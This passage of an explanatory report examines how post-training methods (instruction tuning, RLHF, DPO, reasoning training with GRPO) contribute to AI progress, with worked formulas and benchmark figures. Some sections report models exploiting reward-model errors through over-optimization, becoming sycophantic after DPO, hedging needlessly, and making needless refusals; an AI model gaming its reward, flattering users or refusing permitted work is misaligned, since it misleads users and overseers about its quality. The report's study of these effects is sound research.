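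Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) took this idea to an extreme in *LIMA*. Their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough. They tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, most of them from question-and-answer sites and the rest largely written by the team.

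People then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of the same LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 examples that another model had written.

The 43% includes ties, so GPT-4 still won most of the time. A more basic problem is that people judging open-ended answers may reward style, which is what the hypothesis says tuning changes. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested this in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, using GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. They tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA data and another on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the maths copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged the answers by the LIMA study's instructions, it preferred the LIMA copy's answer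 84% of the time and the maths copy's less than 1% of the time.

Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by type of mistake. Tuning on about 100 examples removed most formatting errors, but reasoning errors kept falling as the researchers added thousands more. In another experiment, they introduced news from after the base model's pre-training data ended. A model already tuned on multi-step questions used the new facts much better than the base model did.

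This shows that 1,000 general examples are not enough for everything, and that a model can learn facts after pre-training. It is less clear whether the model learned to reason, because reasoning errors would also keep falling if the base model could already solve the problems some of the time and training made it more reliable.

Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* defends a weaker version of the idea, in which post-training mostly draws out and strengthens valuable behaviour already latent in the base model, but the change can be large and go beyond style. The essay compares a base model to the chassis and engine of a Formula 1 car, which a team keeps all season while making the car much faster by improving everything else. For example, the average score of the open model OLMoE Instruct rose from 35 to 48 between versions, although its developers left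 most of its pre-training unchanged. This is good evidence that a fixed base model can have a lot of unused potential, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from instruction tuning, since the essay's definition of post-training also includes preference training, reinforcement learning and extra training on high-quality text near the end of pre-training.

Interconnects also discusses the main evidence for the opposite view, a maths dataset that kept improving models as it grew to 14 million examples. Most of that improvement came early, which is consistent with elicitation, though diminishing returns are also common when a model learns something new. It is hard to know whether a skill is entirely new to a model, because hardly anyone can check all of its pre-training data.

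The exact mixture may not matter much for dividing credit between compute and methods, because in both views the benefit of tuning depends on the base model. Raghavendra and colleagues found that larger models gained more from additional examples than smaller ones in the same family. Some of the apparent gain from tuning is therefore a benefit of pre-training compute that appears only after tuning.

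### Practising for the test

Instruction tuning also complicates the estimates of algorithmic progress described earlier. If developers add more exam-style questions to their training data each year, newer models will get higher scores from the same compute even if they have improved at little else. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this training on the test task. The model never sees the test questions, so this isn't cheating. A developer might even do it unintentionally, for example by choosing the pre-training data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores.

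They studied 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and divided them at November 2023, around when developers began to report such practices. They then fitted

A = α × max(0, log C − c_e) + θ × N + r

Here A is accuracy, C is pre-training compute, r is the score from random guessing, c_e is the compute at which models start to beat guessing, and α is how fast accuracy rises after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. This advantage was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

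Next, they trained every model further on the same data for each test. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to 0.5 points on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models had improved far more, in some cases from random guessing to well above it.

The researchers also reproduced the original gap by training some of the older models on the practice data. These models then scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than the older models that had not been trained on it. After both groups were trained further on practice data, the difference shrank to 0.6 points.

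On MMLU, the newer models' advantage seems to come from the format of the test. MMLU normally lists four answers and has the model pick one. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked which answer the model rated the most probable continuation of the question, the gap fell to 0.8 points. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, normally use this second method, and newer models had almost no advantage on them. When the researchers rewrote those questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Memorized test questions can't easily explain this, because the questions were the same in both formats.

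The maths result is harder to interpret. The practice data contained about 200 million tokens, enough to teach older models some of the maths that newer ones may have learned from better pre-training data. Better data usually counts as algorithmic progress, so the result would then mean that this kind of progress happened but takes little training to copy. The newer models also tended to be smaller and to train on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. This should have made them slightly worse for their training compute but didn't, and they need less compute to run. Llama 3 8B, for example, roughly matched Llama 2 70B with similar pre-training compute.

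Still, the effect on estimates of progress could be large. Suppose that ten times more compute adds 20 points on MMLU. A lead of 7.3 points would then correspond to a 2.3-fold compute-equivalent gain, and a lead of 0.5 points to only a 1.06-fold gain. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also compared the best accuracy available at each level of compute before and after the newer models arrived. On this measure, equal practice cut the apparent progress to about a sixth on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K.

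The comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, which implied a 2- to 5-fold gain per year, is especially vulnerable to this problem because it relies on MMLU scores and GPT-3 was released before instruction tuning became common. The regression by Mertens and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, so some of the shared progress it found may be due to exam practice becoming more common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses 38 benchmarks, so it depends less on any one format, but its method would still count practice for those benchmarks as better software. The estimate by Ho and colleagues largely avoids the problem because it measures how well models predict ordinary text.

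Training on the same practice data can also be described as a very effective way to reduce the compute a model needs. Among the older models, the compute needed to beat random guessing on MMLU fell from 1.3 × 10^22 to 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP after training on 64,000 practice examples, a 23-fold reduction. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) reports that tuning on a task lets weaker models start to succeed at it. Whether this counts as progress depends on what one wants to forecast. The reduction is a real gain for anyone who needs a model to answer multiple-choice questions, but it is little indication of how much better the model will be at other work.

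The problem has continued with newer models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) examined fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba maths model, that outscored base models by an average of 27%. The gap almost vanished after every model had adapted to the test through reinforcement learning. One exception, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, had learned from a stronger teacher model and kept its lead.

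## Preference training

Instruction tuning teaches a model to copy good answers, so someone has to write them. People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Preference training, which usually follows instruction tuning, uses such comparisons to train the model. The original version was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times its size.

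### Fitting a reward to comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers for instruction tuning. They then ranked four to nine model-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser.

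The team used these pairs to train a reward model, which is a language model altered to output a single number, the reward, for each answer. The training relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the rewards of two answers, r_A and r_B, into the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two responses have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every reward would not change these probabilities. The loss for each pair is −ln P, where P is the probability that the formula gives to the response the person chose.

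Reward models can't predict people's preferences perfectly, because people disagree. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of pairs, and reward models correctly predicted the choices of contractors who weren't in their training data about 70% of the time.

### Training against the reward

In the last step, the instruction-tuned model writes answers to new prompts and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. This step needs no further human judgements. The goal is to maximize the average, over the model's own answers, of

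r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability the model now assigns to that answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability it assigned before this step. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. The constant β sets how heavily this change is penalized. If an answer has become ten times as probable as at the start, the logarithm is 2.3, and a β of 0.1 subtracts 0.23 from its reward.

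*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, gives two purposes for the penalty. The penalty discourages the model from giving the same kind of high-scoring answer every time, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, for which its scores are most reliable.

### Removing the separate reward model

RLHF is complicated to run, because the developer has to train several models and generate new answers throughout. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to pursue the same goal without a separate reward model. They started from the known solution to the penalized objective:

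π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is very hard to calculate, since it involves a sum over every possible answer. But the equation can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β × ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β × ln Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the gap between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. For a winning answer w and a losing answer l, the gap is

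g = β × [ln(π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)) − ln(π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x))]

and the loss is −ln(1 / (1 + e^(−g))). Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on this loss. Suppose that β is 0.1 and training has doubled the winner's probability and halved the loser's. Then g is 0.1 × ln 4, or 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% chance that a person prefers the winner. The loss is still high, so training continues to push the two apart.

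In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at summarization and dialogue. DPO also requires less compute, but this has little effect on a developer's total training compute if preference training was only a small part of it.

### Replacing human judges

Models can also supply the comparisons. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early mixture of human and model feedback. Alongside a reward model trained on human preferences, OpenAI had GPT-4 classify answers using a written rubric, for example as a refusal in the desired style or a rambling one. OpenAI used these classifications as an extra reward to discourage both harmful answers and needless refusals.

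Some developers now use models for nearly the whole process. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the DPO data for Olmo 3, a family of fully open models. For 125,000 pairs, a model with 32 billion parameters wrote the "preferred" answer and one with 0.6 billion wrote the "rejected" one. The developers assumed that the larger model's answer would be better, so nobody compared the two. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs. Using models this way is much cheaper than paying contractors, but, as in distillation, the trained model also benefits from compute spent on other models.

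### The hundredfold comparison

Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to human-written summaries 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time.

About a third of this advantage over imitation at 6.7 billion parameters came from the feedback models learning to write longer summaries. The comparison also mixes the effects of the method and of better data. Collecting the feedback took thousands of hours of paid work, and the team could not afford to test how well imitation would have done if contractors had put the same effort into writing summaries for the model to imitate.

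InstructGPT produced a larger gap. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, the contractors preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a model about 135 times as large, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had the examples. It also beat a version with instruction tuning but no preference training 73% of the time, so preference training improved the model beyond what instruction tuning had achieved. Training the larger InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days, or about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, which is 1.6% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-3.

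On the task of giving customers an answer they like, RLHF helps roughly as much as a 100-fold increase in compute, and the estimate by Davidson and colleagues for following instructions was even higher. The ratio is so large partly because extra pre-training barely helps with this task. When a user asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 responded with three more story prompts, and a larger base model might only have written better prompts.

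The small model's advantage disappears on a task that both models attempt but that requires more skill. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether models could remove specified offensive words from a sentence. Success depended much more on size than on preference training. The largest GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and the largest InstructGPT 35.6%, while an InstructGPT model with about 1.3 billion parameters succeeded 2.5% of the time.

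Ouyang and colleagues found that preference training lowered InstructGPT's scores on reading comprehension, common sense and translation from French, a drop they call an "alignment tax". They recovered most of the loss by mixing some ordinary pre-training into the final step.

### GPT-4 before and after

OpenAI's GPT-4 report includes a more direct test of capability. OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams to the base model and to the model after RLHF. The average score was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after.

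| Exam | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| LSAT (law school admission) | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| SAT Math | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| AP Psychology | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| Average of all 28 | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15. The large changes on single exams may be mostly noise. For example, the 13-point drop on the microeconomics exam amounts to only four of its 30 questions. If ten times more compute would have added 20 points to the average, a rise of 0.3 points is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.04.

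This test probably understates the practical benefit, because OpenAI's prompts contained solved questions with explanations, which showed the base model what to do. OpenAI did not compare the models on essays and other free responses, where it expected the base model to be at an unfair disadvantage. RLHF also had effects that exam averages don't measure: GPT-4 became much better at rejecting common misconceptions, but its confidence in an answer became a worse guide to whether the answer was right.

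Preference training adds little to estimates of algorithmic progress based on exam-style benchmarks, but it would add a great deal to estimates based on people's choices between chatbots. The second kind of estimate may be more relevant to customers. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues studied, while classification and question answering, the usual tasks in public benchmarks, made up only about 18%.

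### Optimizing too far

A reward model only approximates what people want, and enough training against it will exploit its errors. When Stiennon and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty, they found that people liked the summaries more after light optimization but less after heavy optimization, even though the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually its scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

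Measuring this carefully with human judges would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They treated its scores as the truth, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimized language models against the smaller ones. They also tried a simpler method than reinforcement learning, called best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed

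best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

where α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the penalty. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still fitted.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization against a reward model than one with 1.2 billion, which is weak evidence that the benefit shrinks as models grow. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the best true reward available at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result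 may depend on their settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods over-optimize even though they don't use a separate reward model. It also found that the formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning describes these methods well.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived and tested a rule in which the achievable gain grows roughly as

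√(min(ln M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 choices by a 70-billion-parameter model, and the rule fitted well. Taken literally, it implies that going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 25%. Allowing more drift without more data doesn't help either, because once K exceeds ln M the data are the limit. A developer therefore can't keep improving a model just by buying more comparisons of the same kind.

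### Length, hedging and agreement

Reward models also learn people's biases and can exaggerate them. Stiennon and colleagues asked contractors to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit made the summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. The 2024 study of DPO found that models with less capacity rely more on length, and that correcting for length did not eliminate over-optimization.

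Instructions to judges can have similar effects. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT began by saying that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it learned to hedge because they had told the contractors who judged its answers to reward humility.

Using models instead of people doesn't remove these problems. Sycophantic agreement, or going along with the user when the model shouldn't, more than doubled in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after DPO and stayed high through later training. The increase was larger with the pairs that nobody had judged than with the GPT-judged ones. Ratings by people or models can thus rise because answers have become longer, more cautious or more agreeable, and converting such a rise into an equivalent amount of compute would overstate progress.

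### Alongside reasoning training

Reasoning training rewards answers that a program can check, so it doesn't need a model of human preferences. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek avoided learned reward models when it first trained DeepSeek-R1 to reason, because it expected the model to exploit their errors during long training. DeepSeek added preference rewards only in the last stage. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), this stage was meant to make the model more helpful and less harmful while also refining its reasoning.

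The KL penalty has become less common for the same reason. In *Q&A 3*, part of a course on RLHF, Lambert agrees with a viewer that developers often drop the penalty when rewards can be checked, because over-optimization is mainly a danger when the reward is a learned approximation.

Other developers do preference training before reinforcement learning, and in that order it seems to help with reasoning. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports gains from each of three stages: instruction tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Reinforcement learning improved the model more when it followed DPO than when it directly followed instruction tuning.

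Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia report a similar result in *Nemotron-Cascade*. They used RLHF before separate rounds of reinforcement learning on maths, code and other subjects, and report that RLHF itself improved reasoning, partly by making answers less wordy. The full sequence raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score by 7 points on a 2025 mathematics contest and by 14 points on a programming benchmark, but most of its stages were not preference training. Lambert notes that the field has not accepted this sequence as the state of the art.

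RLHF left GPT-4's exam scores almost unchanged, but these results suggest that preference training may add little by itself and still make later training more effective. If so, removing one stage at a time would overstate the stages' combined gain, as it did for the parts of a transformer, and testing each stage alone would understate it.

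## Chain-of-thought and reasoning training

Reasoning training teaches a model to write out long intermediate steps before it answers, by rewarding answers that a program has checked are correct. The usual estimate is that this improves a model about as much as using ten times more training compute. But models trained this way also use far more compute each time they answer, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from a better method.

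### Why written steps help

A transformer does about the same amount of arithmetic for every token it writes, roughly 2 FLOP per parameter, however hard the question is. It also has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do one after another before it has to commit to a token. Suppose a shop receives 23 boxes of 48 pencils and sells 367 pencils. A model that has to state the remaining number immediately must multiply, subtract and settle on the first digit in one pass through its layers. A model that writes out its working can do this instead:

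20 × 48 = 960

3 × 48 = 144

960 + 144 = 1,104

1,104 − 367 = 737

Each line is easy. If the working takes 50 tokens, the model gets 50 more passes of computation. It can also read what it has already written, so it can use the 1,104 from the third line when it writes the fourth.

Jason Wei and other researchers at Google tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They put eight solved problems in the prompt, with the working written out, and the model wrote out its own working in the same way. The table gives the results for Google's PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

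| PaLM model | Prompt with answers only | Prompt with written steps |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

With chain-of-thought prompting, the middle-sized model beat the largest model without it. Both had trained on about the same amount of text, so the compute-equivalent gain on this test was at least 9. For the smallest model, the gain was below 1, because small models wrote fluent reasoning steps that made no sense. The benefit of chain-of-thought prompting depends strongly on model size, and a researcher who tried it only on small models in 2022 would have had reason to drop it.

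Wei's team also tested whether the extra computation was enough by itself. Models prompted to write a row of dots instead of reasoning steps scored about the same as they did without any steps. Writing the steps after the answer didn't help either. So models seem to need the intermediate results, not just more computation, at least without training to use the dots.

A second technique, self-consistency, uses even more compute. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google (2022) had the model solve each problem 40 times and took the most common final answer. This works because wrong solutions tend to reach different answers. If a model is right 40% of the time and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, the right answer will nearly always be the most common. The largest PaLM model's score on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. A 20-billion-parameter model called UL2 only went from 4.1%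 to 7.3%, so small models again gained little.

### Rewarding correct solutions

Models such as the original GPT-4 improved when users asked them to think step by step, but Epoch AI notes that the returns diminished sharply as the chains of thought grew longer. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely known model trained to make long chains useful. OpenAI kept the details secret. In January 2025, DeepSeek published its own method with DeepSeek-R1, which scored about as well as o1.

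DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), starts by having the model write a group of solutions to the same problem, for example 16. A program gives each solution a reward, such as 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. (DeepSeek also gave a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places.) The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of its group:

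A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward of solution i, mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and A_i is the solution's advantage. If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves some of the time.

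The last step adjusts the model to maximize the average of

min(ρ_i × A_i, clip(ρ_i) × A_i)

where ρ_i is how many times more probable solution i has become since the model wrote it, and clip(ρ_i) is the same number held within a set range around 1. Maximizing this makes good solutions more probable and bad ones less so, and the limit keeps one batch from changing the model too much. PPO, the usual algorithm for preference training, does something similar but needs a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory and compute.

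The reward does not depend on the intermediate steps, so a solution with a flawed argument and the right answer earns as much as a perfect one. Even so, when DeepSeek applied this training directly to its base model, the model began to write longer solutions without being told to, and to go back and check its work. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME contest rose from 15.6% to more than 70%, and to 86.7% with a majority vote.

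### Ho and Berg's estimate

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training. They asked how many times as much pre-training compute GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would have needed to match o1. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the training compute and scores of OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions, the gain was about 9x.

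A simplified example shows how the conversion works. Suppose the curve has the form

ln(s / (1 − s)) = a + b × log10(C)

where s is the score and C is training compute. If the ordinary model scores 50% and the reasoning model 75%, the left-hand side rises from 0 to 1.10. With a slope b of 1.15, the equivalent increase in compute is 10^(1.10/1.15), or about 9. With a slope of 0.79, which is what Mertens and colleagues found for MMLU-Pro, the same improvement would be worth a factor of 25. The gain depends at least as much on the slope as on the reasoning model's score.

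Ho and Berg repeated the exercise for other OpenAI models and two sets of maths problems, and then for Anthropic's Claude. For Claude, they had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Anthropic calls 3.7 without its "extended thinking" mode an upgraded version of 3.5, so this is plausible but not certain. The gains for Claude fell between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10, and varied by subject. With the largest thinking budget, the gain on Mock AIME, a set of contest-style maths problems, was four times the gain on GPQA.

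Ho and Berg point out that the method may understate the gain. Later GPT models had better pre-training methods as well as more compute. Attributing the benefits of those methods to compute makes the curve too steep, so it underestimates the extra compute needed to match o1. Ho and Berg also had few models, and some may have been trained on the test questions. They had too few models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI to fit a curve.

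They suggest that reasoning training plausibly produced a larger gain than the transformer, at least on these benchmarks. This is hard to reconcile with the factor of 352 that Gundlach and colleagues later gave for the transformer, though their number is a long extrapolation and concerns text prediction.

Newer data help check part of the estimate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's pre-training losses after OpenAI had published its own. Later reinforcement learning doesn't change a model's pre-training loss, so two models with the same loss probably have the same or very similar base models. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists a loss of about 0.904 for both GPT-4o and o1, and 0.902 for o3. This supports Ho and Berg's choice of GPT-4o as the starting point for o1, and their more speculative choice of it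 for o3. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), GPT-4o scores 127, o1 scores 142.5 and o3 scores 149. GPT-4.5 scores only 137, despite a much lower loss of 0.876.

These index scores also allow a rough second estimate. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, ten times more compute adds 0.39 to capability, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 apart. The same two models are about 24 points apart on Epoch AI's public index, so ten times more compute corresponds to about 9 points. On that index, o1 scores 13 points more than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is equivalent to roughly 30 times more compute. The lowest slope from the three LLaMA families gives 130 times instead, and the highest gives 20. The estimate of 30 is somewhat higher than Ho and Berg's central estimate, though the slope comes from models much smaller than o1.

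Reasoning models also do better outside mathematics. Ho and Berg compared pairs of reasoning and ordinary models on all of Epoch AI's benchmarks. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks, and rose by more than 5 percentage points on most of the others. The exceptions included GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photograph was taken, and a test of creative fiction. A program can't easily mark a short story, which may be why training helped so little with fiction. But reasoning models did better at AidanBench, a test of open-ended creative answers, so ease of marking doesn't fully explain which benchmarks improved. Benchmarks also tend to use tasks with clear right answers, which are easier to test, so a tenth probably understates the share of real work that doesn't benefit.

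### Better training or longer answers

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could split the gain into two parts. They attributed the improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking to reasoning training, and the rest to longer answers. The two parts were about equal on a logarithmic scale, so if the total gain is a factor of 10, each contributed a factor of roughly 3.

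The split is imprecise because 3.7 writes two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 even without extended thinking. Extended thinking multiplies the output by a further 10 to 20. A fairer comparison is to fit a line to 3.7's scores at several output lengths and estimate its score at 3.5's length. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
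|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The 6 points credited to reasoning training on MATH understate its contribution. The calculation adds training first and length second, which makes training look mostly like a way to spend more compute on each question. The order matters, as it did when Ho and colleagues divided credit between compute and methods. A model without reasoning training makes poor use of extra length. If it gained nothing from longer answers, adding length first would credit all 34 points to training. Averaging the two orders would then give training 20 points and length 14. The true figure for training is probably below 20, since ordinary models do gain something from thinking longer.

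### Trading training compute for inference compute

Nearly all of this gain usually counts as algorithmic progress, because training compute excludes inference, and Ho and Berg think the reasoning models they studied took less than 20% more compute to train than the ordinary ones. Whether a developer would see the gain as a saving depends on how much the model is used.

Take a developer that can either train a model with ten times more compute or add reasoning training to its current model. Set the current model's training compute at 1 and let S be the compute needed to answer all its users' questions briefly. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with ten times the training compute has about 3.2 times as many parameters, so each token costs 3.2 times as much to produce. If reasoning makes answers 15 times longer and the extra training costs little, the totals are

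larger model: 10 + 3.2 × S

reasoning model: 1 + 15 × S

The two models need equal compute when S is about 0.76. If S is 0.1, the reasoning model needs 2.5 units of compute and the larger one needs 10.3. If S is 2, they need 31 and 16.4 units, respectively. Reasoning therefore saves the most compute on hard questions that few people ask, or when a model can keep its answers short on easy ones. It also lets a developer offer an ability without waiting for a bigger training run.

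Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued that this could change the business of AI. Developers used to pay a large cost up front and little for each additional user, which favoured a few big companies. If the next hundredfold increase in compute goes into answering questions, costs will rise with use, and smaller companies might find it easier to compete. Epoch AI disagrees that the shift will be large. Developers could already trade one kind of compute for the other, for example by training a small model on more text, and most such trades favour using similar amounts of compute for training and inference. The price of any fixed level of ability has also fallen, which weakens Ord's point, though answers from the most capable models remain expensive.

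### How far the training can scale

Early reasoning training used little compute compared with pre-training. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly 20% of the compute used to pre-train its base model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek later disclosed that R1's training had taken 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for the base model. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used even less, under 1% of its base model's pre-training compute, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used under 0.01%, though both had first trained on solutions written by other reasoning models.

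Compute for reasoning training could grow quickly because it started small. OpenAI said that o3, released four months after o1, used ten times as much training compute, almost certainly meaning compute for reasoning training. Epoch AI expected such growth to last perhaps a year before slowing to the growth rate of overall training compute, about 4-fold a year.

Reasoning training's share of total training compute has since grown, though few developers publish it. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart with about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that post-training for DeepSeek-V3.2 used more than 10% as much compute as pre-training. Anthropic gives no share. But according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that most Claude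 models released that year, including ones that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train in total. A run the size of R1's could grow tenfold only about twice before exceeding that total, so for these models at least, tenfold increases every few months can't have continued for long.

More compute also has to keep producing improvement. OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 show scores on AIME rising in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied this more systematically in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 chip-hours of experiments. They found that the results followed an S-shaped curve:

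R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of test problems the model solves, R0 is that share before training, and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. If B is 1, a developer gets 90% of the possible gain with 9 × C_mid and 99% with 99 × C_mid. The middle of such a curve looks straight on a logarithmic axis, so OpenAI's charts are compatible with it. Khatri and colleagues could also predict the later part of a run from the earlier part, including for one run of 100,000 chip-hours.

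Most of the design choices they tested changed only how quickly a model approached its performance ceiling, A, but a few raised the ceiling. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, for example, increased A from 0.52 to 0.61. A compute-equivalent gain can't describe a change like this well. Below 0.52, the better recipe saves a finite amount of compute, but no amount would get the old recipe to 0.55. Larger models also had higher ceilings, so reasoning training doesn't make pre-training compute obsolete.

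Developers may run short of suitable training problems before they run short of compute. The problems must be hard enough to teach the model something and have answers a program can check, and Epoch AI warns that developers may struggle to find or generate enough different ones. Early results were also less dramatic than some people expected. Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had thought scaling up reinforcement learning might produce a sudden leap in programming. Progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

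### New abilities or more reliable ones

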